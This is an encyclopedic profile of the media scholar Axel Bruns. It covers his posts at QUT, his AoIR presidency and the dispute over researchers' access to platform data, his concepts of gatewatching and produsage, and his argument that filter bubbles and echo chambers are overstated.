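# Axel Bruns: Career, Books and Main Ideas

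## Education, university posts and the presidency of the Association of Internet Researchers

Axel Bruns (born 1970) is a German-born media scholar who studies how people find, share and argue about news on the internet. He is a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. Researchers know him for coining "gatewatching" and "produsage", two terms for ordinary users doing work that editors and publishers used to do, and for arguing that "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers" explain far less about public debate than most people think. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2022, Bruns counted more than 25,000 citations on Google Scholar and reported that Scopus, a commercial citation database, ranked him second in the world among social media scholars over the previous five years. People write CVs to promote themselves, and the ranking depends on who counts as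 a social media scholar, but the citation total is easy to check.

### Physics, English and an online journal

Bruns first studied physics, spending two years at the University of Hannover and completing the Vordiplom, the intermediate degree that German students then took on the way to a full Diplom. In *5 Things You May or May Not Know about Me*, Bruns (2007) explained that he stopped there because he saw how hard it would be to get to the parts that interested him, such as astrophysics. His studies gave him some useful technical knowledge, but he valued even more the training in argument he got from watching lecturers build up advanced mathematics from the definitions of 1 and 0.

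By 1998 Bruns was an honours student in English at the University of Queensland. David Marshall, who taught the honours class on new media, suggested that his students start a web-only academic journal with proper peer review, quick publication and a one-word theme for each issue. Bruns (2008) recalled in *M/C Turns Ten Today!* that the students had little idea what this would involve but set to work anyway. They launched *M/C: A Journal of Media and Culture* at a Brisbane internet café on 23 July 1998. The first issue's theme was "new", and UQ News' *New Internet journal ready to launch* (1998) lists Bruns among the issue's contributors. He dates the founding to 1997 and others to 1998. Both can be right, since by his account Marshall had the idea about half a year before the launch.

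The journal struggled to gain academic recognition. Mitchell (2008), in *The Politics of Open-Access Publishing*, describes fights with the host school over server space and over whether an article in *M/C* "counted". For a time the school refused to recognise its own staff's articles there as academic publications, although the journal was on the Australian government's register of peer-reviewed titles. The school thereby gave up the funding those articles would have brought. Mitchell was one of the journal's editors and gives their side of the dispute. In 2004 the editors moved *M/C* to QUT, where Bruns was already teaching. Bruns has been a contributor, web designer and production editor, and is still general editor after more than twenty years. *M/C Journal* has never charged readers or authors. Its 29th volume, in 2026, includes his essay on the death of Twitter.

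In 2000, Bruns started a second online journal, the creative writing journal *dotlit*, with Donna Lee Brien and Philip Neilsen of QUT, according to *Professional Information* (Bruns, 2003), a page on his own site that he has since updated. The University of Queensland awarded him a doctorate in media and cultural studies in 2002 for a thesis on websites whose users gather and discuss the news.

### The posts at QUT

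In May 2005, the year his first book came out, Bruns still held the lowest academic rank. Bruns (2005) complained on his blog about the application for promotion to lecturer, which required a four-page case, a twenty-page case and another twenty pages of evidence. He rose quickly after that. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists him as an associate professor from 2009 to 2014, attached to the Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation (CCi). The centre was funded by the Australian Research Council (ARC), the national funder behind most of his large projects. He was one of the centre's chief investigators, the senior researchers responsible for the work done under a grant. From 2010 he also ran an ARC project mapping what Australians published on blogs and social networks, and from 2012 another on social media during natural disasters.

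Bruns then received an ARC Future Fellowship, a grant that supports one researcher for several years. He used the A$870,398 to study how information moves between different media in Australia. QUT's *Professor Axel Bruns* dates the fellowship from 2013 to 2017 in its list of awards but gives a 2014 start in its list of projects, while his CV gives 2014 to 2018. The grant number begins with "FT13", so the ARC most likely awarded the money in its 2013 round and Bruns began work the year after.

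There is similar confusion about when Bruns joined the Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC), his academic home at QUT. The Conversation dates his professorship there from 2014, but Jean Burgess, who had worked with him on the blog-mapping project, founded the centre only in 2015. His professorship does go back to 2014. QUT's marketing office captioned a portrait of 17 October that year "Professor Axel Bruns from the Creative Industries Faculty", and HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, has kept the picture and caption on its site. He joined the DMRC when it opened and went on to lead its Digital Publics programme.

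He still held the chair in late 2026. QUT's *Academic Leads* page lists him as a professor in the School of Communication. On 30 August he wrote about new articles by "my team" at the DMRC (Bruns, 2026, *Another Update from the Road*), and in the last week of November he blogged from a communication conference in Perth (Bruns, 2026, *AANZCA 2026*). He is also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), where several universities research automated systems together. Since 2022 he has held an Australian Laureate Fellowship for work on polarisation.

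| Years | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 2002 | PhD, University of Queensland |
| 2009–14 | Associate professor, QUT |
| 2010–13 | Chief investigator, CCi |
| 2014– | Professor, QUT (in the DMRC from 2015) |
| 2014–18 | ARC Future Fellow |
| 2015–21 | Vice-president, president and past president, Association of Internet Researchers |
| 2020– | Chief investigator, ADM+S |
| 2022– | Australian Laureate Fellow |
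| 2022 | Fellow, Queensland Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| 2023 | Fellow, Australian Academy of the Humanities |
| 2025 | Fellow, International Communication Association |

The Australian Academy of the Humanities announced Bruns's election as a fellow on 22 November 2023. Campbell (2023), in *ADM+S researchers elected Fellows of the Australian Academy of the Humanities*, calls the fellowship the highest honour for humanities scholars in the country; 31 people received it that year. Existing fellows of the International Communication Association elect new ones, subject to its board's approval, so his election there is a fair sign of what senior people in the field think of him. Both times, Bruns gave much of the credit to his colleagues at the two centres.

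### Six years in office

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) is a membership body for scholars of any discipline who study the internet, and it describes its yearly conference as the main event in the field. Its members elect a vice-president, who becomes president after two years and then stays on the executive for two more as past president. Bruns was elected in 2015 and served as vice-president until October 2017, president until October 2019 and past president until 2021. By the time of his election, he had attended every conference since 2003 and had chaired the 2006 conference in Brisbane.

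In an interview for AoIR's *2017-2019 Incoming Executive Committee* (2017), Bruns said that he wanted the executive to better reflect the association's international membership. The vice-president, past president, secretary and treasurer who took office with him all worked at American universities (AoIR, 2017). Of the nine people on the next committee, which AoIR (2019) announced in May 2019, two did; the others came from Australia, Estonia, Britain, Italy, Singapore and New Zealand. This was the change Bruns wanted, but the members elected the committee, so it is unclear how far he caused it.

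The annual conference was well attended, with more than 500 participants in Montréal in 2018, according to Lutz (2018) in *Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) Annual Conference*. Under Bruns, the association added a series of one-day "flashpoint" symposia on urgent topics. The first, in Urbino in June 2019, was about closed groups, locked platforms and vanishing content.

The association's best-known product of the period is the third version of its ethics guidelines, for which the credit belongs mainly to the working group's chairs, aline shakti franzke, Anja Bechmann, Michael Zimmer and Charles Ess. AoIR set up the group at its Berlin conference in October 2016, when Bruns was vice-president, and published the guidelines in December 2019, two months after his presidency ended (AoIR, 2019). They supplement the guidelines from 2002 and 2012, and cover research with big data and AI,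 ethics at every stage of a project, and the protection of researchers themselves. By the time they appeared, the most contentious question in the field was whether outsiders could trust internet researchers with people's data, and Bruns was closely involved in that debate.

### The quarrel over platform data

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data from another in bulk. Social media companies built theirs for app developers, but researchers found they could use them to collect millions of public posts. Bruns had more at stake than most researchers because he and his colleagues had used ARC money to build TrISMA, a system that followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Australian Twitter accounts.

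In March 2018 *The Guardian* reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters using Facebook data. The data came from a personality-test app that had gathered information on up to 87 million users. Its developer, Aleksandr Kogan, was a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. On 4 April Facebook sharply reduced the data outsiders could get through its APIs for public events, groups and pages, with immediate effect. The same day it shut down Instagram's public API, almost four months ahead of schedule. Netvizz, a tool that many scholars used to study Facebook, then failed a new review for reasons Facebook never made clear. Twitter tightened developer registration in July. It also declined to renew the academic licence of Texifter, the only commercial data service that catered for scholars, and Texifter closed in September.

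Three weeks after Facebook's announcement, Bruns published an open letter, signed by him as president of AoIR and by 28 other scholars. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Bruns (2018) argued that the companies were locking out independent research that could warn society about their problems, while people who meant harm would keep finding ways round the rules. The letter contained four demands. Any university researcher whose project had passed ethics review should get access. There should be a separate API for research, with terms that required work in the public interest. Researchers should be free to deposit data in controlled archives so that others could check their results. And the companies should deal with the research community as a whole instead of a favoured few; in 2013 Twitter had offered data grants and accepted six of more than 1,300 applications.

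A year later, Bruns published the article that gave the episode its name, *After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019). He wrote that scholars had lost the ability to study abuse, hate speech, trolling and disinformation campaigns at scale, and so to find out whether a platform's own design and rules made them worse. He also accused the companies of using the scandal to escape scrutiny. His main example was Social Science One, a body that two American professors, Gary King and Nate Persily, had set up with Facebook to pass data to selected projects. Its founders looked for research questions that would be useful to the company or "orthogonal" to its interests. Its call for proposals ruled out investigating internal corporate policies or using the data for advocacy or journalism. King and Persily could also reject a proposal that had already passed peer review and ethics review, based on private knowledge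 they did not have to disclose.

The restrictions are documented, but the motive for them is harder to establish. Bruns worked from company statements and press reports, and conceded that the damage to research might have come about "by accident or design". Clavert (2024) agrees with him that the scandal was an excuse, and adds that Facebook had begun to restrict access in 2015, for commercial reasons. That makes privacy look like a poor explanation for the closures, but it also means that Facebook may not have been thinking about critical scholars. The treatment of ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, fits Bruns's charge better. ProPublica had promoted a browser plug-in that let volunteers record, without an API, the advertisements Facebook showed them. In early 2019 Facebook, again citing people's safety, scrambled the code of its pages so that the plug-in could no longer recognise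 advertisements.

Bruns saw four options for researchers, each with drawbacks. They could stop studying the biggest platforms, which would leave those platforms' users to fend for themselves. They could lobby the companies, though he thought only legislators could force them to change. They could work with the data that remained, at greater cost and with gaps. Or they could break the rules by scraping, which means using a program to copy data from web pages. On Facebook, that might require fake accounts that deceived real people, and he expected the companies to win any technical race against scrapers.

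Some of the best objections came from people close to Bruns. Cornelius Puschmann had edited a book on Twitter with him and signed the open letter, but in a published reply Puschmann called the years of easy access a "Wild West" in which academics collected huge datasets under few constraints and did not always serve the public. He thought that partnerships with industry would not solve everything but might bring more privacy and more reproducible results. He also defended the founders' veto at Social Science One, writing that the body was too young to have much of a governing structure and that the veto was there to make sure researchers from around the world got a share.

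Rebekah Tromble gave a keynote at AoIR's own symposium in Urbino, which Bruns summarised in his blog post *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (2019). According to Bruns, she told her audience to get over themselves, because the companies had never meant their APIs for research. She called Cambridge Analytica an academic scandal, since Kogan was an academic and plenty of other researchers also collected all the data they could before they had a research question. She argued that researchers could not defend this by saying the posts were public, because users rarely understand who may study their posts, and a scholar's archive can preserve material that somebody later uses against the person who wrote it. Tromble also doubted that the data were as good as people assumed, as she had compared Twitter's free APIs with a full commercial dataset and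 found large, unannounced biases in what they returned. She published her critique as *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021).

The two sides differ over who should supervise researchers. Neither denies that users need protection or that society needs the research. The open letter relied on universities and their ethics boards, and Kogan is an awkward case for that view. Bruns answers that Kogan said he had built the app for Cambridge Analytica, not as a Cambridge scholar, and that Facebook admitted he had obtained the data through the proper channels. This shifts much of the blame to Facebook, but it does not address Tromble's complaint about the habits of other researchers. Bruns seems to have accepted part of that complaint. In the abstract of *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, a keynote he gave in Frankfurt in March, Bruns (2026) wrote that the disruption had led many researchers,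 himself included, to examine how and why they had used such data.

Access to platform data got worse in the meantime. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company charged more for its API than most academics could afford. Bruns made notes on a survey of 168 research groups, which found that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform, though the most affected groups may have been more likely to reply. In 2019 he had named Reddit as a place where full data remained available. Reddit now forbids the use of its users' posts for machine learning, according to the University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research*.

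The European Union's Digital Services Act has since obliged large platforms to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" to society. Several companies have responded with "clean rooms", closed computing environments where researchers can analyse data but export little or none of it. In 2026 Bruns examined the most prominent of these, the Meta Content Library, with Laura Vodden, a data scientist at the DMRC who has worked inside it. The library covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta offered it as the replacement for CrowdTangle, a tool that had let researchers download public posts in bulk. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 but gave approved applicants full access to the library only in November, so researchers had much less to work with during the last months of the American presidential campaign.

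Bruns and Vodden accept that stray copies of data are a valid worry, but they hold that sharing data among academics has extremely rarely caused real harm. Their objections to Meta's system are mostly practical. Researchers must write their own code in Python or R, which many media scholars cannot do. Researchers also usually cannot take out even a small sample, label it by hand and bring it back. In the newer version of the system, Meta wipes the working files on the first of every month because users may have since deleted some of the posts, which makes it very hard to follow anything over time. Bruns and Vodden would weigh that concern against the value of the historical record, which includes the deleted posts of presidents and propagandists. Small universities and those in poorer countries will struggle most with these restrictions.

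Meta could fix many of the listed problems without letting the data out, for instance by keeping files for the length of a project or adding tools for manual coding. But it could not fix the isolation between clean rooms, because researchers cannot carry data from one company's clean room into another's. Anyone who wants to follow a rumour from Facebook to TikTok has to run two separate studies and compare the totals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok were breaching their transparency duties under the Act. Bruns and Vodden call the proceedings encouraging and want regulators, in Europe and beyond, to press much harder.

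## Gatewatching and produsage: the thesis and the books on user-made media

The abstract of Bruns's 2002 thesis, *Resource Centre Sites*, already contains the two words he became known for, "produsers" and "gatewatchers". The thesis, which he put on his website in 2004, is about a type of website that was new at the time. Enthusiasts for a subject such as computing or cinema went there for news, rumours, background reading and conversation, and supplied much of it themselves. Bruns called these users "produsers" because they were also producers. He also called them "gatewatchers" because they could not control what anyone else published on the web, but could watch it and tell each other what was worth reading.

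He treated several large sites as case studies, comparing what appeared on them with what their creators told him by email about how they worked. *Gatewatching, Not Gatekeeping* (2003) uses two interviews from 2001, one with Jeff Bates, a co-founder of the technology news site Slashdot, and the other with Aliza Dichter, senior editor of MediaChannel, which collected reporting about the media from more than 1,000 affiliated outlets. Asking the people in charge was a good way to learn what a site was for, but not why some ordinary readers contributed and others did not, which critics of produsage would later want to know.

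### From gatekeeping to gatewatching

A newspaper has limited space, so somebody has to decide what goes in. Media scholars call this gatekeeping. In *Gatekeeping, Gatewatching, Real-time Feedback*, Bruns (2011) divides it into three stages, which he had worked out in his 2005 book. Readers have almost no say in any of them. At the input stage, reporters choose which events to cover, guessing what their editors will accept. At the output stage, editors choose from what the reporters have written. At the response stage, the paper prints a handful of readers' letters.

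Indymedia, a network of activist news sites that began with the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organisation in Seattle, did away with all of this. Anyone could submit a story, the software published it immediately, and anyone could comment. There were about 150 Indymedia sites by the mid-2000s, but open publishing also let spammers and racists post. Bruns later judged the way the network ran itself "thoroughly unsustainable".

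Slashdot found a compromise that lasted longer. In February 2004, for example, it ran a story about RDF and OWL, two standards for describing data on the web in a form that software can interpret. The World Wide Web Consortium had just approved them. A reader presumably sent in the story, since Slashdot had no reporters and Bates had told Bruns that readers' submissions made up "100%" of its news gathering. Staff then chose which submissions went on the front page. In 2001, Slashdot received about 500 submissions a day and had eight people to choose among them, not counting sales and technical staff. A typical story was a short introduction with a link to the source. So many readers followed these links that they sometimes overloaded the other site's server, which people called getting "slashdotted".

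Readers then commented below the story, other users rated the comments, and anyone could choose to hide low-scoring comments on their own page. Bruns was himself gatewatching Slashdot when he noted on his blog that the discussion of the RDF story contained "a host of useful links for further reading".

Slashdot therefore still had a gate at the output stage, although Bruns described the site as almost totally open. In Scholz's *Interview with Axel Bruns*, from around the time of the 2005 book, Bruns suggested that users put up with the editors because the editors interfered little and left the comments alone. The bigger change was in how readers responded. A letter to a newspaper arrives after the story is finished, whereas comments on Slashdot corrected and added to the story, and were often the best part of it.

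Bruns summed up the difference by saying that gatewatchers "publicise" news rather than publish it. This makes them fast and lets readers check the sources. It also makes them dependent on other people's reporting, including its mistakes, and leaves more work to the reader. Bruns acknowledged all this in 2003. He also argued that a gatewatcher's own bias would matter less because readers were more likely to look at the originals. This argument is weaker, since he gave no evidence that they did.

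### The book of 2005 and its sequel

Bruns has written that he introduced the term "gatewatching" in 2005, but it appears in his thesis and is at least three years older. *Gatewatching: Collaborative Online News Production* (2005) added a way to compare sites by which stages they had opened and how far. Some let readers vote on submissions or edit them, while others had volunteer editors remove the worst submissions. Bruns also emphasized more strongly that online news is never finished, since every report becomes material for the next person's comment.

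Bruns drew on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who in 1980 had called for a "second tier" of media to monitor and criticise the main one. Bloggers sometimes played that part. Before Australia's 2007 election, several polling experts used their blogs to correct newspapers' interpretations of the polls, and their forecasts were right. *The Australian*, a national newspaper, dismissed them in an editorial as "sheltered academics and failed journalists" but later hired one of them.

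In *Gatewatching and News Curation* (2018), Bruns writes that the first wave of citizen media ended when news organisations took over the format and some of the best-known writers. He calls the book a sequel to his 2005 one, and admits that he could not have foreseen then what Facebook and Twitter would do to news. Sharing a link took less commitment than running a blog, and anybody could do it. The Reuters Institute's 2016 survey of 26 countries found that more than half of news users shared, commented on or otherwise contributed to news coverage in an ordinary week.

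Gatewatching also became a group activity. When someone shares or likes a report, the platform shows it to more people, so thousands of these small choices together make some stories more visible than others. Journalists took part too. Andy Carvin of National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, followed the Arab Spring from his office in the United States by collecting posts from people there and asking his followers to help verify them. Bruns concludes that social media were now absorbing journalism, as newspapers had earlier absorbed blogging, and that reporters had to work by the rules of platforms they did not control.

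In a chapter that shares the book's title, Bruns (2022) describes the resulting news as "demotic", meaning roughly "of the people", rather than democratic. Attention goes to whatever the crowd amplifies, and the quality of the result depends on how knowledgeable and varied the crowd is. If its members are too alike, they may drown out critical voices.

The revision fits the way most people now come across news, but it broadens the concept considerably. The gatewatcher of 2003 read several sources, picked the useful ones and explained why. Someone who shares a headline with one tap may have done none of that. Bruns can rightly reply that these shares matter collectively, whatever each person intended. But the platform's ranking software does much of the selecting, because it uses the shares to decide how visible each story is. In 2003 Bruns had already discussed Google News as a form of automated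 gatewatching and wondered how far algorithms could rival people.

### Produsage and its four principles

People were making more than news together online, and Bruns wanted a word that would also cover Wikipedia and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. He called this kind of work produsage, which he defines as the "collaborative and continuous building and extending of existing content" to improve it. His book *Blogs, Wikipedia, Second Life, and Beyond* (2008) rests on four principles, which he explains again in a later chapter, *Beyond the Producer/Consumer Divide*. To see how well they work, suppose somebody starts a Wikipedia article about a small river in Queensland.

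Bruns calls one principle of produsage "open participation, communal evaluation". On Wikipedia, anyone may edit an article, and the users decide among themselves what stays. Bruns argues that the more people check the text and add to it, the more likely it is to improve. He told Scholz that Wikipedia works because it has a massive number of contributors, but not every page does. The principle should work for an article on a president, but an article on a minor river might attract three editors in ten years, and a mistake about the river's length could survive for most of that time.

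"Fluid heterarchy, ad hoc meritocracy" means there is no fixed chain of command. People gain standing through good contributions and lose it when they stop. If a hydrologist corrects the river's flood records, other editors may start deferring to her even though no one appointed her. But Wikipedia also has administrators with powers ordinary users lack. In an interview with the media scholar Henry Jenkins, Bruns warned that a growing disconnect between the administration and everyday contributors could threaten the project's survival (Jenkins, 2008, *From Production to Produsage*). He suggested giving contributors visible scores for the quality of their past work, as Slashdot did, along with some recognition for outside expertise.

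The river article fits "unfinished artefacts, continuing process" best. It has no final edition, and its history page keeps the earlier versions. Bruns compares Wikipedia to a palimpsest, a manuscript that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. A bad edit can make the article worse for a while, but he expects the article to improve in the long run if the good edits outweigh the bad. He was worried to find that many otherwise knowledgeable people did not know they could look up the history.

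The last principle is "common property, individual rewards". Anyone may copy and adapt the article, as long as they credit it and share their version on similar terms. The hydrologist earns no money but gains a reputation, though most readers will never open the history page and see her name.

The best evidence for openness is what happened to Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. Bruns says Nupedia largely failed because contributing was far too difficult, and that Wikipedia took off once its founders let everyone contribute. But openness alone is not enough. Plastic, a discussion site modelled on Slashdot, gave its users even more control over editing, yet it had about 30,000 registered users compared with Slashdot's 600,000. Bruns thought Plastic lacked a clear subject that people cared about.

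### Peer producers, prosumers and YouTube

Some new media scholars saw no need for the word "produsage". The legal scholar Yochai Benkler already had the term "commons-based peer production" for people working together as equals on something they are all free to use. Bruns accepts "commons-based" and "peer" but objects to "production", which he thinks implies managers directing work towards a set goal. Wikipedia grows more haphazardly than that. However, Benkler described the new forms of production as "radically decentralized", so he plainly did not mean work directed by managers. The two men describe much the same thing, though Bruns puts more emphasis on the work never being finished, and on people who come to use something and end up improving it.

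He differs more substantially from Alvin Toffler, the American futurist who coined "prosumer" for a customer who takes part in production, for instance by giving a manufacturer design information. Bruns focuses on Toffler's phrase "willing seduction of the consumer into production". In Bruns's view, the customer hands over both money and ideas while the company gets the benefit. Produsers, by contrast, work for each other on something they hold in common. They also have to interact, so Bruns does not count NASA's Clickworkers project as produsage. Its volunteers marked craters on images of Mars as well as trained scientists did, but each worked alone and NASA combined the results.

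Wikipedia is an easy case, since Bruns had it in mind when he wrote the four principles, but YouTube is harder to classify. Bruns (2008) opened an article in *The Fibreculture Journal* by citing Google's purchase of YouTube, Yahoo's of Flickr and Rupert Murdoch's of MySpace as signs that business had embraced user-made content. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, most visitors only watched, and the site did not pay the people who uploaded videos. YouTube was open, since anyone could upload, and viewers' ratings provided some communal evaluation. But a video was usually a finished work that strangers could not revise, and it did not belong to a commons. Google owned the servers, set the rules and sold the advertising. By the four principles, YouTube as a whole was not produsage, although a group of users remixing each other's freely licensed clips might have been.

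Bruns does not always apply such a strict standard. He has also written that in many of these spaces users are necessarily producers of the shared knowledge, "regardless of whether they are aware of this role". On that reading, even someone who only watches is a produser, because each view affects what the site recommends. But Bruns dislikes Toffler's idea of the prosumer precisely because it describes a person who adds value to a company's product without noticing. The strict version is more useful, even though it leaves out most of what people do on commercial platforms.

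### Who contributes and who profits

The strict version is also less vulnerable to the objection that few people contribute. Bruns conceded the point in 2008, telling Jenkins that Wikipedia reflected only the opinions of its contributors, who tended to be richer and better educated than average, and that in this sense it was "itself elitist". As a remedy, he wanted schools to stop blocking Wikipedia and to teach pupils how to trace an article's history, and then how to take part. He could add that produsage describes how contributors work together, which does not require everyone to contribute. But his argument about quality relies on a large and varied crowd, so it matters who is missing. People also need time as well as skill to contribute. Bruns wrote in 2022 that many would-be news bloggers gave up because the work took more time than they could find.

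Bruns was early to complain that unpaid work enriches platforms. In 2003 he pointed out that Slashdot was commercially owned and carried advertisements, so its owners might profit from volunteers, though he suspected that running the servers used up the income. In *The Moral Economy of Web 2.0*, his notes on a keynote by Jenkins, Bruns (2007) recorded the quip that users make all the content and corporations keep all the revenue. The next year he told Jenkins that companies could harness "the hive", harvest it or hijack it. He counted building an honest business around free software as harnessing, and luring a community onto a commercial site to make money from its work as hijacking, with Facebook as a possible example. He expected hijackers to do well for a while and then lose the community's trust.

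In *Beyond the Producer/Consumer Divide*, Bruns calls it utopian to reject all corporate involvement, and proposes terms for it instead. Company and community should share control, and people should be able to move between them. The product should stay open to further changes, and the company should have no exclusive right to the content. Many software firms already work with open-source programmers in roughly this way, and have good reason to, since the programmers can copy the code and leave. Bruns had noted in 2003 that Slashdot's contributors could not do the same, because only people with access to the server could copy its database. Users of Facebook and YouTube are in a similar position, and it is hard to see why the owners of such platforms would accept his terms unless forced to.

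The anthropologist S. Elizabeth Bird objected more broadly to what media scholars were choosing to study. According to Bruns's notes in *Researching Today's Transforming Audiences* (2009), she said in a London keynote that not everyone would become a produser and that researchers should look at all audiences, including mainly passive ones. In *Are We All Produsers Now?* (2011), Bird argued that enthusiasm for online participation could obscure what audiences do away from the web, especially outside the West, and how powerful media companies still are.

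Bruns can fairly say that he never thought everyone was a produser in the strict sense, and he has written a good deal about companies. He has less of an answer on audiences away from the web. Unlike posts and edits, shouting at the television leaves no trace that a researcher can count. The subtitle of his 2008 book, *From Production to Produsage*, did not help his case either, as it sounds like a prediction that produsage would replace production. The looser meaning of "produser" has since reached textbooks. *Produsers*, a chapter in *Communication Theory for Humans*, applies the word to media audiences in general, but questions whether they are as active and politically engaged as theorists of participation suggest.

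Alongside his own books, Bruns edited collections that brought in other people's research on the same developments. He and Joanne Jacobs edited *Uses of Blogs* (2006) when blogs were still the main way for individuals to publish online. QUT's *Publications by year* lists three later ones: *Twitter and Society* (2014), which he edited with Puschmann and others, the *Routledge Companion to Social Media and Politics* (2016) and *Digitizing Democracy* (2019). The titles follow his own move from the tools people used to publish towards the effect of platforms on politics, also the subject of the short book he wrote in 2019, *Are Filter Bubbles Real?*

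## The case against filter bubbles and echo chambers

In 2001 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet could keep citizens from running into views they did not go looking for, and that democracies need such encounters. A few years earlier the technologist Nicholas Negroponte had looked forward to the "Daily Me", an online newspaper that would show each reader only what interested them. Sunstein thought such services would leave people in "gated communities" with few experiences in common, and he saw the bitter dispute over the 2000 presidential election as an early sign. He called these closed groups echo chambers.

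Eli Pariser, an activist and tech entrepreneur, was more worried about the choices that software makes for people. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011) he described asking two friends to search for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news and the other got investment information, although both were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast. Pariser concluded that personalisation was giving each user "a unique universe of information", and later said much the same about Facebook's news feed. It is plausible that when people click on stories they agree with, the software offers them more, they click on those too, and opposing views gradually disappear from their screens without anyone deciding to remove them.

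In *Are Filter Bubbles Real?*, Bruns (2019) argues that people have greatly overstated the influence of filter bubbles and echo chambers, as part of a wider moral panic about social media. He argues that the terms are too vague to test, and that anyone who defines them strictly will rarely find examples. Most people get information from varied sources, and the most hostile partisans know their opponents' views very well. He concludes that polarisation must have social and political causes, and that blaming technology distracts from them.

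### Following and talking

Neither Sunstein nor Pariser clearly defined "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", and some scholars use the two terms as synonyms. In the article *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) points out that researchers have had to invent their own definitions, so one team can find filter bubbles where another, measuring something else, finds none. A well-known study of American political blogs during the 2004 election found "mild echo chambers" but gave no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber.

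Bruns's own definitions of echo chambers and filter bubbles depend on what people do on a platform. An echo chamber emerges when the members of a group "choose to preferentially connect with each other, to the exclusion of outsiders", for instance by following only one another on Twitter. His definition of a filter bubble replaces "connect" with "communicate", which covers comments and @mentions (messages that name another user).

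Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev oppose a new dam, and each follows only the other three. They argue with the dam's supporters, whose posts they find through a hashtag, and 15 of the 20 messages they send in a week go to supporters. They are in an echo chamber but not in a filter bubble. If each of them also followed nine supporters, but they sent all 20 messages to each other, they would be in a filter bubble but not in an echo chamber.

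Bruns suggests measuring this with the E-I index, which is the number of external links minus the number of internal ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when every link stays inside the group, to +1, when every link leaves it.

| | Follows inside / outside | E-I index | Messages inside / outside | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber only | 12 / 0 | −1 | 5 / 15 | +0.5 |
| Filter bubble only | 12 / 36 | +0.5 | 20 / 0 | −1 |

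These definitions are easy to apply, but the one in the second row is far from Pariser's, because Bruns defines a filter bubble without reference to filtering. Pariser was worried about what software hides, and neither definition measures what people see. The four friends in the second row would get the same scores whether they read the supporters' posts every morning or never read one because the platform ranked those posts too low.

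### How closed is closed?

Bruns's best evidence is on search engines, where Pariser's argument began. *It's Not the Technology, Stupid* (Bruns, 2019) cites three studies that compared different users' results for the same searches. Mario Haim and colleagues created artificial users with different interests, searched Google News in Germany and found "only minor effects" of personalisation on the diversity of the results. Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis studied human users in the United States and found that Google News repeatedly directed them to the same few large outlets. Tobias Krafft and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record the results of thousands of volunteers. The lists were very similar, and in 5–10% of cases they were identical, including their order.

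That last figure also means that at least 90% of the lists differed somehow, so the argument depends on how small the differences were. According to Bruns, they were substantial only between people in different countries or with browsers set to different languages. In a later chapter, also called *Filter Bubble*, he suggests that search engines instead send everybody to too few sources, and that this may drive people who want something different towards fringe sites.

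For his case on social media, Bruns can draw on his own work with three colleagues, which mapped who followed whom on Australian Twitter in 2016. Accounts clustered around shared interests such as politics and sport, but few clusters were isolated from the rest. The exceptions were the pornography cluster and a group of educators who kept to a strictly professional network. Norwegian Twitter looked much the same. These findings are good grounds for doubting that Twitter as a whole had split into isolated groups, but they are weaker evidence about individuals, since a network can be well connected overall while many people in it hear mostly from one side.

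Bruns also discusses Williams and colleagues' study of climate-change hashtags, which had results similar to the first row of the table. Users mostly, though not exclusively, followed and reposted people who agreed with them, but they freely @mentioned people in other camps.

How much this proves depends on how closed a group must be to count as an echo chamber or filter bubble. Bruns writes that the threshold "must remain unclear for now", but in practice he sets it high. The members of a "hard" echo chamber would also have to avoid outsiders everywhere else on the platform, which he thinks would take almost cultish devotion. Hardly anyone would meet that standard, so a critic could fairly complain that it makes his argument too easy to win. Bruns can answer that Sunstein and Pariser predicted the fragmentation of society, which would take far more than a mild preference for like-minded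 company. That is a good reply to them, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that platforms somewhat narrow people's political reading.

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results depended heavily on the method. Researchers who analysed links and interactions on a platform usually found echo chambers, whereas those who surveyed people about all the media they used usually did not.

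Bruns was therefore right that the findings depend on definitions and methods. But Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the evidence on the whole supports the existence of echo chambers, while Bruns concludes the opposite. They count clusters of like-minded users as support, but Bruns expects such clusters wherever people share an interest. Most of the studies looked at particular communities, such as vaccine opponents or Trump supporters, so the count of 76 is a poor guide to what ordinary users experience.

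### Mixed company

Bruns relies mainly on surveys for evidence about ordinary users. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that only 23% of American Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users thought most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter of social media users had blocked or unfriended someone over politics, which Bruns takes as a sign that unwelcome views kept reaching them. He puts this down to "context collapse", the mixing of relatives, colleagues and old friends in one audience. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen also found that people who came across news on social media by accident used more online news sources than people who did not use social media.

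In *Book review*, written for the LSE, the political theorist Ignas Kalpokas (2020) praises Bruns for showing how few studies the filter bubble theory rests on, but he is not persuaded and counts himself among those who blame social media for political ills. He objects that Bruns gives very little support for the claim that people keep a varied media diet, at a time when they are using traditional media less. He also thinks Bruns neglects psychology. People enjoy having their opinions confirmed, so they may ignore other views even when those views are easy to find. Fletcher and Nielsen's survey is a partial answer to the objection about media diet, but a person can use more sources without using more varied ones, and people do not always remember accurately what they have read.

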